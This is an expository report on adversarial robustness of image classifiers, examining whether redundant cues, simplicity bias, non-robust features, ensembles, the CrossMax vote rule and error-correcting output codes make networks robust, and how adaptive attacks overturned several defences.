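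Tsipras and colleagues show that ordinary training can produce this vulnerability. For one common type of linear classifier, and with slightly stronger weak cues, it gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% under attack, while adversarial training uses only the strong cue. Ordinary training keeps 10,000 extra cues here and adversarial training removes them, contrary to the third premise, in which training for efficiency removes the extra cues. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports a similar pattern inside small networks, where adversarially trained models drop more features than ordinary ones.

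Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) derived a rule for weighting cues in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*. When the noise is normal and independent, the best linear classifier against an l-infinity attacker, who can change each cue by up to ε, weights each cue by its strength minus ε and ignores cues weaker than ε. If ε is 0.06, cues with strengths of 1, 0.3 and 0.03 get weights in the proportion 0.94 to 0.24 to 0. Against an l2 attacker, when the two classes are equally common, the classifier that is most accurate without an attack is also the most robust, so using weak cues does not reduce robustness.

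Tsipras and colleagues found the same behaviour in linear classifiers of handwritten digits. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while the robust one ignored those below a certain correlation threshold. They also trained a robust classifier without adversarial training, using only the more informative pixels. As they included more pixels, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell.

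The model proves that such a conflict can exist, but by design every weak cue in it is weaker than the attack. At an attack budget of 0.01, averaging the weak cues gives 97.7% accuracy under attack, compared with 95% for the strong cue. Above a budget of about 0.014, the strong cue does better.

Changing the kind of attacker can also make the weak cues more reliable than the strong one. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) gave the attacker in the same model an l1 budget, which limits the sum of the absolute changes. A budget of 2 can flip the strong cue from +1 to −1. The weak cues add up to 300 on average, with a standard deviation of 100, so subtracting 2 from their sum makes almost no difference. The weak cues are also more reliable when the attacker shifts or rotates the picture, because in this model moving the strong cue to another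 position hides it, while shuffling the weak ones has no effect.

The weak cues in this model always supply three standard deviations of evidence in total. Spreading that evidence over more cues affects each limit differently.

| Weak cues | Strength of each | l-infinity change tolerated | l2 change tolerated | l1 change tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3 | 30 |
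| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 3 | 300 |

If the attacker may choose between an l-infinity change of 2η and an l1 change of 2, neither kind of cue is safe. Tramèr and Boneh prove that every classifier's error, averaged over the two attacks, is then at least 50%, no better than always giving the same answer. The effect was much smaller in real networks. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, training against several kinds of attack at once usually raised error by 5 to 10 points compared with training against each alone.

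### The "abuse of redundancy"

In *One Bit Matters*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2018) drew the general lesson that redundancy causes adversarial examples, and they recommended removing as much of it as possible. They started with a small network that checks whether two bits are equal and also receives an irrelevant third bit. They tried nine settings for the two weights that connect the third bit to the network. Only the setting with both weights at zero had no adversarial examples. Each of the others failed on four or six of the eight possible inputs.

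Wang and colleagues' theorem uses sufficient statistics, which are summaries of the input that keep everything it reveals about the label. A minimal sufficient statistic has the lowest possible entropy, the average number of bits needed to record it. They define redundancy as the entropy of a network's features minus the entropy of a minimal sufficient statistic. They prove that if the features are sufficient and adversarial examples exist, then the features are not minimal.

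This definition of redundancy does not measure repeated information. Nine exact copies of a coin flip have an entropy of 1 bit, the same as one copy, so by this definition they contain no redundancy. A minimal summary can also use many cues, since the average of all k equal cues above is a minimal sufficient statistic. Even if the theorem were right, it would therefore not count against overlapping cues.

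It is also wrong as stated, and an example that Fawzi and colleagues published three years earlier shows why. Images in the first class contain a vertical line, and images in the second contain a horizontal one. Every pixel is also slightly brighter in the first class and slightly darker in the second. With 25 pixels and a brightness shift of 0.01, the pixels add up to 5.25 in the first class and 4.75 in the second. A classifier that checks whether the total is above 5 is always right, so its single feature, "above or below", is sufficient. The feature is also minimal, because it takes 1 bit, the least that two equally common classes allow. Yet darkening every pixel of an image in the first class by slightly more than 0.01 changes the classifier's answer, even though the line is still vertical. The proof by Wang and colleagues builds a smaller set of features by giving all adversarial inputs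 the features of one arbitrary ordinary input, but it does not show that the new features still predict the label.

The experiments are more interesting than the theorem, but they measure different things. Networks needed more weights to memorise attacked digits than to memorise ordinary ones. Attacked images also had a higher estimated entropy, though the difference was small on CIFAR-10 (9.60 for ordinary images and between 9.62 and 9.94 for attacked ones). Neither result concerns the cues that a classifier uses. In a third experiment, which is closer to that question, Wang and colleagues retrained networks with different shares of attacked images and found that the more robust networks had lower entropy in their last layer of features. That fits the Tsipras model, in which a robust classifier discards weak cues. But they estimated the entropy only on attacked images that had fooled the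 network, and the comparison does not separate the effect of low entropy from that of adversarial retraining.

Their practical advice was to apply lossy compression to the input, rounding it more and more coarsely until accuracy begins to drop. Rounding can remove weak cues, but it can also mask the gradient, so a gain against standard attacks would be weak evidence of robustness.

Later work has not settled whether using more or less information makes networks more robust. Jacobsen and colleagues argued in 2019 that excessive invariance, or ignoring too much of the input, makes networks vulnerable. According to the reading notes *Adversarial Examples* (2019), they could turn an image into something plainly different without changing a network's output scores at all. By contrast, Steunou and colleagues compared two ways of compressing images before classification, one of which lets each compressed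 number depend on only a few pixels. This sparse version lost accuracy more slowly under attack, both on handwritten digits and on a two-class version of CIFAR-10. They attribute this to sparsity shrinking the weights, but removing pixels can also shrink the score, and robustness depends on the ratio of the two. In November 2026, Meymani and Razavi-Far wrote in *On the Impact of Feature Reduction Techniques on Adversarial Attacks* that the effect of feature reduction on robustness was still insufficiently explored across classifiers and attacks.

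### What the first premise needs

For the linear classifiers above, the rule from Dobriban and colleagues makes the value of each cue exact. Against an l-infinity attacker with budget ε, the best margin that a set of cues with strengths m_1, m_2 and so on can offer is

√( sum of (m_i − ε)² over the cues with m_i > ε ).

Only cues stronger than the attack add to the margin, and those that are barely stronger add much less than they would without an attacker. With ε = 0.5, a hundred cues of strength 0.6 give a margin of 1, the same as a single cue of strength 1.5. Without an attacker, the hundred cues would give a margin of 6 and the single cue 1.5.

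Redundancy appears harmful in the Tsipras model because only one of the model's cues can withstand the attack. If the model had three such cues, each right 95% of the time and wrong independently of the others, a majority vote among them would be right 99.3% of the time, with or without the attack. This redundancy would remove nearly all of the conflict between accuracy and robustness that the 10,000 weak cues created.

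The cues must be independent under attack as well as in clean data. Ears, whiskers and fur may vary independently from cat to cat but still depend on the same patch of pixels. If one permitted change to the picture can corrupt ten cues together, a majority vote of 100 cues survives only four such changes, rather than the 49 it would survive if each change corrupted one cue. A strong cue also doesn't help a classifier that cannot detect it. In the line images, no linear classifier can detect the line's direction, so every perfectly accurate linear classifier must rely on brightness.

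Even when all this holds, the first premise is too strong, because robustness does not always need redundancy. In the Tsipras model, a single cue is enough for 95% robust accuracy, and redundancy becomes necessary only when the target is higher than any one surviving cue can reach. Determining whether photographs offer several cues that are strong enough, and whether trained networks use them, requires data as well as arithmetic.

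## Which cues trained networks use, and which they ignore

A photograph of a car usually shows wheels, headlights and windows, and any one of them may be enough to identify it. According to the first premise, a robust network has to use several such cues. Ordinary training only penalises wrong answers on the training data, so a network can avoid the penalty by using either one cue or many.

### Shortcuts

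*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails in more demanding conditions. Its best-known example is a network that recognises cows in meadows but not on beaches, because it has learned to detect grass. The standard test doesn't expose the mistake because its photographs come from the same source as the training photographs and also show cows on grass.

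In a simpler demonstration, they trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left corner of the image, and the moons in the other two corners. The network could have separated the classes by shape, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It learned to use location instead, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere.

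A network that recognises cows by reliably detecting grass may be hard to attack and still fail on a photograph of a cow on a beach. Grass that fills half a photograph is a strong cue, and an attacker who can change each colour value by only 8/255 can't turn it into sand. A faint pattern in the cow's fur might be just as useful on the beach as in the meadow, but an attacker could erase it. A second cue helps with shifted data if it stays valid in the new setting, but it helps against an attack only if it is strong compared with the change the attacker is allowed to make.

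Geirhos and colleagues also wrote that standard networks rely heavily on texture and largely ignore an object's overall shape. They illustrated this with a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin, which such networks classify as an elephant. Pictures that set texture against shape are better evidence that networks prefer texture than that they ignore shape, because a network would classify this cat as an elephant whether it gave texture slightly more weight than shape or could not detect shape at all.

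### Networks that settle for the simplest cue

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) avoided this ambiguity by building data sets in which every cue was known. It measured a cue's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to use it. For the simplest cue, one class has values between 0.1 and 1 and the other between −1 and −0.1, so one threshold separates them. For a "5-slab" cue, the two classes alternate in five bands along the number line, so separating them takes four thresholds. The main data set had one linear cue and 49 independent 5-slab cues, and each of the 50 predicted the label perfectly on its own.

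One experiment trained networks on inputs with one linear cue and 49 complex cues, then tested which cues the networks used by shuffling some of them among the test inputs, so that they no longer matched the labels. Performance was measured by AUC, which is how well a network's outputs separate the classes (0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect). Shuffling the linear cue reduced the AUC to 0.5. Shuffling all 49 complex cues left it at 1.0 and barely changed the networks' output scores. The result was the same for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and for a network with 2,000 hidden units trained on 249 complex cues. When the linear cue was removed, networks trained on the same amount of data learned the complex cues and reached 100% accuracy, so the original networks could have learned them too.

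The image version stacked a handwritten digit and a CIFAR-10 photograph in each image. Every image in the first class showed a zero and a car, and every image in the second showed a one and a truck. Four standard image classifiers reached essentially perfect accuracy using only the digits, and swapping the photographs made no difference. Yet one of these designs, when trained on the photographs alone, told cars from trucks 95.4% of the time.

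Relying on one cue leaves a small margin (the distance from an input to the decision boundary). In the synthetic data, an input at the edge of its class is only 0.1 from the boundary of a classifier that uses the linear cue. Using all 50 cues could increase this l2 distance by a factor of up to √50, to about 0.71. Shah and colleagues confirmed that the single cue was the weak point by searching for one fixed change that would fool a network on many inputs. In the synthetic data, 99.6% of the l2 change they found was in the linear cue, and for the joined images, 99.3% was in the digit. As in the previous section, though, the extra cues would not help against an l-infinity attacker, who could reach either boundary by changing every cue by 0.1.

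Networks still preferred simple cues when this made them less accurate. In another data set, the linear cue was right only 95% of the time, while 49 more complex cues were always right. Shah and colleagues tried 180 combinations of training settings for each network, and the best networks still used only the linear cue and scored 94% to 95% on new data. In similar experiments, changing the optimiser, adding dropout or penalising large weights did not make networks use more cues, although Shah and colleagues tested only low dropout rates. Dropout encourages a network to spread information over several units, but those units can all depend on the same cue.

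Two standard remedies also fell short:

- **Ensembles.** Shah and colleagues averaged the outputs of independently trained networks. When all the cues were equally simple, different networks picked different ones, and averaging ten of them raised accuracy by about 20% from a starting point of 75%. When one cue was simpler but right only 75% of the time, every network picked it and made the same mistakes, so ensembles of three, five and ten networks all stayed at 75%.
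- **Adversarial training.** On data with ten simple cues and ten more complex ones, adversarially trained networks combined several simple cues but none of the complex ones. With an l2 limit of 0.25 they reached 100% robust accuracy. Using all the cues would in principle have allowed a limit of about 0.62, but at 0.3 and above training failed and accuracy fell to 50%.

Shah and colleagues also trained networks adversarially on the joined images, with an l-infinity limit of 0.3. Robust accuracy rose from about 0% to between 98% and 99%, and they report that the networks still ignored the photographs. The column in their results that should show this seems to be mislabelled, since its values match what shuffling the digits would give. They count ignoring the photographs as a failure, but it may be the best available strategy. A limit of 0.3 is almost ten times the usual 8/255, and a change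 that large could probably erase most of the differences between a car and a truck, whereas the black and white strokes of a digit survive it. A network that followed the previous section's rule of discarding cues weaker than the attack would then ignore the photograph too. These networks also count against the strongest reading of the first premise, because they are highly robust without using the second cue, although each still pools many pixels to recognise the digit.

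### What the theorems cover

Shah and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer ends up with far larger weights on a linear cue than on a 3-slab cue, but only for one specific kind of data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) proved a broader result in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. In their setting, the cues are independent once the label is known. Exactly one cue is linear, meaning that a single threshold on it can separate the classes. At least one other cue also predicts the label perfectly but needs a more complex boundary. If the network is infinitely wide, starts from a suitable scale of random weights and converges under some technical conditions, its output depends only on the linear cue, however many complex cues there are.

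One condition of the theorem is that the gap between the classes is at least 2 along the linear cue and at most 1 along any other cue, so the simplest cue is also the hardest to attack. The theorem therefore shows that networks fail to use cues that would add protection, but not that they rely on a fragile cue over a sturdier one.

Morwani and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in real photographs. They froze an image network already trained on ImageNet and trained a small network on its 2,048 output features. The small network was 93.05% accurate on a two-class task. Its accuracy was still 89.94% when they kept one direction in each photograph's features and replaced everything else with another photograph's features. When they replaced only that direction, accuracy fell to 49.53%, about chance. A new network trained on the features without that direction was still accurate, so the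 first network had left useful information unused. However, a single direction can combine many image cues, as it does in any linear classifier for two classes, so the first network did not necessarily rely on just one cue.

Morwani and colleagues also tried averaging the first network with a second one trained on what the first had ignored. The pair was more robust to random noise in the features than two networks trained in the usual way. They did not test the pair against adversarial attacks.

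### Non-robust features

Other research seems to show that networks use too many cues rather than too few. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that ordinary training leads networks to use any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns that people cannot see. They call these patterns features, but this report calls them cues because they are properties of the input.

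In their definition, a feature is a function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With the label y equal to +1 or −1, the feature is useful if

E[ y · f(x) ] > 0,

which means that it tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after the attacker has made the worst permitted change:

E[ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0.

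A non-robust feature is useful but fails the second test. The weak cues in the Tsipras model are an example.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by changing the training images but not the training method. They started with an adversarially trained network, which should mostly have learned robust features. For each training image, they took a random, unrelated image, adjusted its pixels until the network's last layer of features responded to it as to the original, and gave it the original's label. The new images should contain the cues that the robust network uses, while any other cues come from the unrelated image and have no connection to the label. They repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as a control. The table shows how networks trained on each set performed on the normal CIFAR-10 test photographs.

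| Training images | Training method | Clean accuracy | l2 limit 0.25 | l2 limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Rebuilt from a robust network | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Rebuilt from an ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the third set made the network considerably more robust, although it was never trained on attacked images. The gain is probably real, because Ilyas and colleagues attacked a network trained on a similar set with up to 2,500 gradient steps, and its accuracy levelled off near 48%. Removing cues therefore increased robustness, which is the opposite of what the argument from economy predicts. The network was still much less robust than an adversarially trained one, so the rebuilt images either lost some robust cues or kept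 some brittle ones.

The second experiment tested whether brittle cues are useful on their own. For each photograph, Ilyas and colleagues picked a class at random, altered the photograph by at most 0.5 in l2 distance so that an ordinary network chose that class, and used that class as the label. To a person, the resulting training set makes no sense, with dogs labelled as ships and trucks as cats. A new network trained on it still classified 63.3% of the normal test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

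A stricter version of the experiment relabelled every class as the next one in the list, so dogs were labelled as frogs. A network that learned the visible features of dogs from this set would get every dog in the normal test wrong. The trained network scored 43.7% on that test, so it must have learned a great deal from the small changes.

One critic, Gabriel Goh, showed that a little of the accuracy in the random version could come from robust cues that had leaked into the labels. Another, Preetum Nakkiran, constructed adversarial examples that do not fool other networks and from which a new network can't learn the classes. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist, so non-robust features are one source of vulnerability among others. Their results show that brittle cues carry enough information to classify many photographs, but not how many of these cues a network uses.

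### Why a network stops learning new cues

These two bodies of work are hard to combine. In the framework of Ilyas and colleagues, a classifier uses any feature that reduces its training loss, but the networks of Shah and colleagues ignored dozens of cues that were always right.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, propose a mechanism that could explain both. They assume each class has several cues, which they call views. In their simplest example, each class has two. Both views appear clearly in 80% of the images, and only one does in the other 20%, as when a car is photographed from the front and its wheels are hidden.

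1. The network quickly learns one view for each class. Which one it learns depends on its random starting weights.
2. That view is enough for 90% of the training images, namely all those with both views and half of those with one.
3. Once the network classifies these images with a large margin, they contribute almost nothing to the gradient.
4. Too few images remain to teach it the second view, so it memorises them by their noise. It ends with 100% accuracy on the training data and 90% on new data.

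On this account, the network never learns the second cue, rather than learning it and then discarding it for efficiency. Images that contain both views stop contributing to training once one view is enough to classify them. In Shah and colleagues' data, one simple cue classifies every example, so the network learns only that cue. Natural photographs require more than one cue, so a network has to keep learning new ones, but the cues it learns first may not survive an attack. This way of reconciling the two groups' findings is plausible, but neither group tested it.

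Allen-Zhu and Li have evidence that networks ignore usable cues. On CIFAR-100, a test like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, their individual networks averaged 76.38% accuracy. Averaging the outputs of ten such networks, which differed only in their random seeds, gave 81.13%. Training the ten together as one large network gave only 73.18%, so the extra parameters alone did not lead it to learn more cues.

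They then trained a single network of the original size to imitate the combined outputs of the ten, a method called distillation, and it scored 79.03%. Their explanation is that the combined outputs contain information about cues that plain labels leave out. An output such as "90% cat, 10% car" indicates that something in the picture resembles a car, and the new network must learn that cue to match the output. If so, a network of the original size can hold more cues than it learns in ordinary training. That weakens the second premise, because the extra cues required no extra units or parameters. However, all of these figures are for clean images, and the extra cues may be as brittle as the first ones.

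### Averaging cues that should stay separate

A network can also respond to all the available cues but lose robustness because of how it combines them. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) analysed this in *Feature Averaging* for data in which each class consists of several clusters, as a class of animals might contain cats, dogs and frogs. The data have k clusters in d dimensions, whose centres all have length √d and lie at right angles to one another. Each input is a centre plus random noise.

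Li and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer to tell the two classes apart. It had enough units to assign at least one to each cluster. Instead, every unit for the first class converged on the same direction, the average of all the centres in that class, and the units for the second class did likewise. Apart from scale, the network computes

score(x) = ReLU(p · x) − ReLU(q · x),

where p is the sum of the centres in the first class, q is the sum of the centres in the second, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

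This works on clean data. With ten clusters, five per class, in 3,072 dimensions, an input exactly at a centre of the first class has p · x = 3,072 and q · x = 0. But an attacker can subtract a tenth of each of the five centres in the first class and add a tenth of each of the five in the second. Each subtraction lowers p · x by 307.2 and each addition raises q · x by the same amount, so both end up at 1,536 and the score is zero. The change has a length of only 17.5, or √(d/k) in general.

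A classifier that compares the input with each centre separately is much harder to fool. After the same attack, the input matches its own centre at nine tenths of full strength and each opposing centre at one tenth. To change the answer, the attacker has to move the input halfway to a particular centre of the other class, a distance of 39.2. With 100 clusters, that distance would stay the same, while the averaging network would fail at 5.5.

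The fragile network's units are highly redundant, since nearly all of them are copies of two directions. The robust classifier needs ten directions, so it looks less compact, but it has no spare cues because each input belongs to only one cluster. Its robustness comes from keeping different cues apart, not from having several in the same input. This supports a version of the second premise, that robust representations can look inefficient, but for a reason unrelated to redundancy.

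The proof requires each class to have nearly the same number of clusters, and it requires small random starting weights and a low learning rate. As the total number of clusters, k, increases, the number of dimensions must also grow at least as fast as k to the tenth power, and the number of training examples at least as fast as k to the seventh. For ten clusters, that means on the order of ten billion dimensions, far more than an ordinary photograph has. But Li and colleagues saw the same averaging in a simulation with ten clusters, 3,072 dimensions and 1,000 examples, and it persisted with 50,000 examples. Larger starting weights or a higher learning rate prevented it, so averaging depends on the training settings as well as the data.

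Training with labels that name the cluster and not just the class also keeps the network from mixing cluster centres. Li and colleagues prove that each unit then aligns with a single centre, and that the two-class answer computed from this network withstands input changes of size proportional to √d, the best possible up to a constant factor. A fragile solution still exists, since the researchers constructed a network that fits the finer labels perfectly and mixes the centres, but gradient descent does not reach it. In the simulation, adversarial training also separated the centres without finer labels, though less completely, and it needed a wider network.

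In a test on real images, Li and colleagues merged CIFAR-10's ten classes into two groups of five and divided MNIST's handwritten digits into odd and even. For each data set, they trained one network on the two merged classes and another on the original ten, then combined the second network's ten outputs into a two-class answer. On both data sets, the network trained with ten labels kept more of its accuracy as the l2 limit of a PGD attack increased. When they trained only the last two layers on CIFAR-10 features, the weights for the merged task resembled class averages, while those for the ten-class task aligned with individual classes.

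These results fit the theory but do not isolate the mechanism, since ten labels also give a network more information about every image. The benefit is limited too, because the ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Ilyas and colleagues trained on all ten labels still had 0.0% accuracy against perturbations with an l2 limit of 0.5.

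## Redundancy built in on purpose: ensembles, output codes and smoothing

Ordinary training leaves many useful cues unlearned, but designers can add redundancy. They can train several networks and combine their votes, combine votes from different layers of one network, or show one network many noisy copies of the same image. If redundancy makes recognition robust, these additions should raise robust accuracy even when the attacker knows about them. Most of the ensembles below did very well in their first tests, then lost most or all of the gain under an adaptive attack.

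### Many votes and independent votes

A vote helps only if its members make their mistakes on different inputs. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, put numbers on this. Suppose an attack fools each of k models with probability at most p, where p is below one half. If the models fail independently, the chance that a majority is wrong is at most

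(2√(p(1 − p)))^k.

With p = 0.3 and 101 models that fail independently, the vote fails on fewer than one image in 6,000. Suppose instead that the attack fools all 101 models together on 20% of the images, and fools each one independently with probability 0.125 on the rest. Each model still fails on 30% of the images, but the vote fails on 20%, and adding models cannot lower that rate. Hsu and colleagues also have a bound for correlated failures. With p = 0.3 and a correlation of 0.05 between any two models, it cannot guarantee a failure rate below about 21%, however many models vote.

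Separately trained networks often share weaknesses because they learn from the same data. For linear classifiers, Hsu and colleagues calculated how much of an attack transfers from one to another. If two classifiers have weights of length 1, an l2 attack that lowers the first one's score by 0.5 lowers the second one's by 0.5 times the cosine of the angle between their weights. If the weights pointed in random directions in 3,072 dimensions, the cosine would typically be about 0.02, and the attack would hardly affect the second classifier. But classifiers trained on the same photographs don't have random weights, since both put more weight on the pixels that predict the label. Networks that pack their features in similar ways may share more weaknesses.

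*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) measures how many different attacked versions of an image it takes to fool a given share of a pool of models. It compares three pools of networks that classify handwritten digits. The first varied only the random starting weights, the second also varied the training data and settings, and the third mixed different architectures as well. Fooling the third pool took substantially more separate attacks than fooling either of the other two. Part of the difference may come from networks that are hard to fool at all, because the measure takes its highest value when no set of attacks fools enough of the pool.

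A second experiment mostly avoids that problem. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues took 20 of the varied networks and trained them further on labels from one shared teacher network. After this training, fooling 85% of the pool took far fewer separate attacks, although attacks on individual networks succeeded about as often as before. The robustness of individual networks is therefore a poor guide to how well their combined vote would resist attack.

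Language models make shared mistakes even when nobody attacks them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which examined panels of models that judge other models' answers, adding a second judge trained from a different random seed increased the panel's effective size by only 0.11 judges.

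### Several votes inside one network

The defence in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024), which Zhang and colleagues re-examined, combines several kinds of redundancy, starting with the input. It shrinks each 32 × 32 photograph to 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, scales the smaller versions back up, and stacks them with the original, so the network receives 12 colour channels instead of 3. Each version also gets random noise, a shift of up to 3 pixels and slight changes in contrast and colour. The idea comes from small eye movements, which keep showing the retina the same object in slightly different ways. However, all four versions come from the same photograph, so an attacker can change all of them by altering it. Shrinking cancels a change that alternates from pixel to pixel, but not one that brightens a whole patch.

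They then train a linear classifier on the activations of each layer and combine the classifiers' votes. When they attacked a network's final answer, the classifiers on most of the earlier layers still gave the right one. For example, when a picture of a dog was altered so that the last layer classified it as a car, the middle layers still classified it as a dog. Attacks on an early layer mainly fooled other early layers, and the same held for middle and late layers. However, each of these attacks targeted a single layer, so the apparent independence of the failures may not hold against an adaptive attacker, who would look for one change that fools several layers.

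The last component is the rule for counting votes. If the classifier simply averages the scores, one badly fooled predictor can decide the outcome. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's rule, CrossMax, limits its influence:

1. Subtract each predictor's highest score from all of that predictor's scores.
2. For each class, subtract the highest remaining score that any predictor gives it.
3. Take the median score for each class, or the third-highest if the predictors are layers of one network, and choose the class with the highest result.

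Suppose two predictors score a photograph 5 and 4 for "cat" and 3 each for "dog", while a third, fooled predictor gives 0 for "cat" and 30 for "dog". The average scores are 3 for "cat" and 12 for "dog", so averaging picks "dog". CrossMax's first step turns the cat scores into 0, 0 and −30 and the dog scores into −2, −1 and 0. The second step changes nothing because the highest score for each class is already 0. The medians are 0 for "cat" and −1 for "dog", so CrossMax picks "cat".

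Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested variants of the rule on ten ordinary networks, with changes limited to 4/255. Robust accuracy was 22% with both subtractions in this order, 4% with neither, and 0% with the order reversed. Every variant used the same ten networks, so the gain came from how the votes were counted, not from extra redundancy.

The full defence used no adversarial training. Under AutoAttack at the usual limit of 8/255, it came close to the best adversarially trained network of the time on CIFAR-10 and beat it on CIFAR-100.

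| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Several resolutions only | 41.4% | 25.0% |
| With votes from the layers | 53.1% | 46.3% |
| Three such networks combined | 71.9% | 48.2% |
| Best adversarially trained network at the time | 73.7% | 42.7% |

When Fort and Lakshminarayanan combined three copies of a multi-resolution network, saved at the end of the last three passes through the training data, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 41.4% to 68.0%. So large a gain should also have raised suspicion, because such copies are nearly identical and should share nearly all their weaknesses. It suggests that the vote made adversarial examples harder to find without making them rarer.

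### What the stronger attacks found

Zhang and colleagues tested the version that Fort and Lakshminarayanan had released, a single network that combines votes from its layers. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 62% under AutoAttack but 11% under the adaptive attacks that Zhang's group designed. On CIFAR-100 it fell from 48% to 14%. The results under adaptive attack are better than an ordinary network's 0% but far below what adversarial training achieves.

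Several simple checks would have shown that the first tests were too weak. An ordinary PGD attack with 500 steps did better than AutoAttack, lowering accuracy to 54.0% and 34.6%. When Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss around an image, they found sharp spikes that mostly disappeared once they held the random noise fixed. They also retrained the last layer so that every image had an adversarial example nearby, but the original attack found it only 60% of the time.

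CrossMax probably hides the gradient because each class's score comes from a single predictor, and a different predictor can supply that score as the attack proceeds. The gradient at any step is therefore little help in fooling the other predictors. Other rules for combining predictions can cause a similar problem. The earlier *REGroup* (Tiwari, Madan and colleagues, 2020) combined the last five layers of a network by adding up how each layer ranked the classes. Ranks change in jumps, so their gradient is zero almost everywhere.

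Zhang and colleagues crafted images to fool a plain average of the layers, and many of those images also fooled the original, so the layers did not fail independently once an attacker targeted them together.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also pointed out that attacks on their defence often produced changes that people could recognise, such as cat-like shapes when the target was "cat". They expected models with this property to be robust. Zhang and colleagues replied that robust models often have it, but so do some fragile ones, including this defence and an earlier one called ME-Net.

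The attack in the evaluators' first version ran for up to 20 rounds and mistakenly measured the 8/255 limit in each round from the previous round's output instead of the original photograph. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that the total change could therefore reach 160/255, which explains why the first version reported accuracy near zero. The corrected report also includes an attack that a second team developed at the same time. That attack reduced accuracy to 13.8% on CIFAR-10 and 15.9% on CIFAR-100, so the low scores do not depend on one group's code.

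Fort still thinks the defence is better than those figures suggest. He ran a preliminary test of a stronger version that took votes from all 54 layers of its network, and measured more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under a correctly limited attack. A score just above 20% would be about half the 42.7% that adversarial training had reached. Fort also argues that some successful attacks change what people see, so the resulting images are not adversarial examples by the usual definition. At a lecture, he showed the audience altered images of a house and the sea with a short list of possible classes, and they chose "road" and "mountain", as the model had. But the test was informal and used only two images, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their own altered images resembled the new class.

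### Ensembles trained to disagree

If ordinary networks share too many weaknesses, designers can try to make them differ. In 2019, Pang and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewarded networks for spreading their probabilities differently over the wrong classes. For a cat photograph, one network might give a little probability to "dog" while another gives a little to "frog". The team reported 48% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with changes limited to 0.01, less than a third of the usual limit.

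In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) noticed that the original attacks had taken only ten steps. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy to 26%, and taking 250 steps lowered it to 10%. Making three attempts per image lowered it to 7%, and a different type of attack lowered it to 0%. Training had encouraged the networks to disagree about which wrong answer was second best, but a single change to an image could still push them all towards the same wrong answer.

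More recent ensembles combine diversity with adversarial training. According to *Learning from Peers* (2025), earlier methods either trained all the networks with one shared optimiser, which created conflicts between them, or trained each network on its own weaknesses and neglected attacks on the whole ensemble. Its method trains on attacks against the whole ensemble but updates each network separately. Attacks on one network fooled the others less often than with earlier methods. This gain could come from the adversarial training as much as from the redundancy.

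Another way to use different models is to keep some in reserve. Hsu and colleagues propose replacing a model once an attack on it is discovered, and tested this with small decision trees on tabular data such as credit records. They attacked the best tree, then gave the same altered inputs to other trees that were almost as accurate. The trees whose predictions differed most from the attacked tree's tended to resist best. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could in theory target several trees at once, but argue that this takes a lot of computation and that a change that fools all of them may not exist. They also report that replacement still worked for decision trees under such attacks.

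### Output codes

*Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness* (Verma and Swami, 2019) describes an ensemble whose networks learn different tasks, whereas those in an ordinary ensemble all learn the same one. Each class has a codeword, a string of bits, and each bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question such as "is this a cat, a ship or a truck?" The networks predict the bits, and the classifier chooses the class with the nearest codeword. In the paper's 32-bit code, any two codewords differ in at least 16 places, so the classifier still chooses the right class when up to seven bits are wrong. In the usual scheme, with one output per class, codewords differ in only two places, so the classifier cannot correct any errors.

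Verma and Swami knew that the count of seven was optimistic, because correlated errors reduce the effective distance between codewords. They therefore split the bits among several networks, each of which still produced several bits. They reported 57.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 0.031, or about 8/255.

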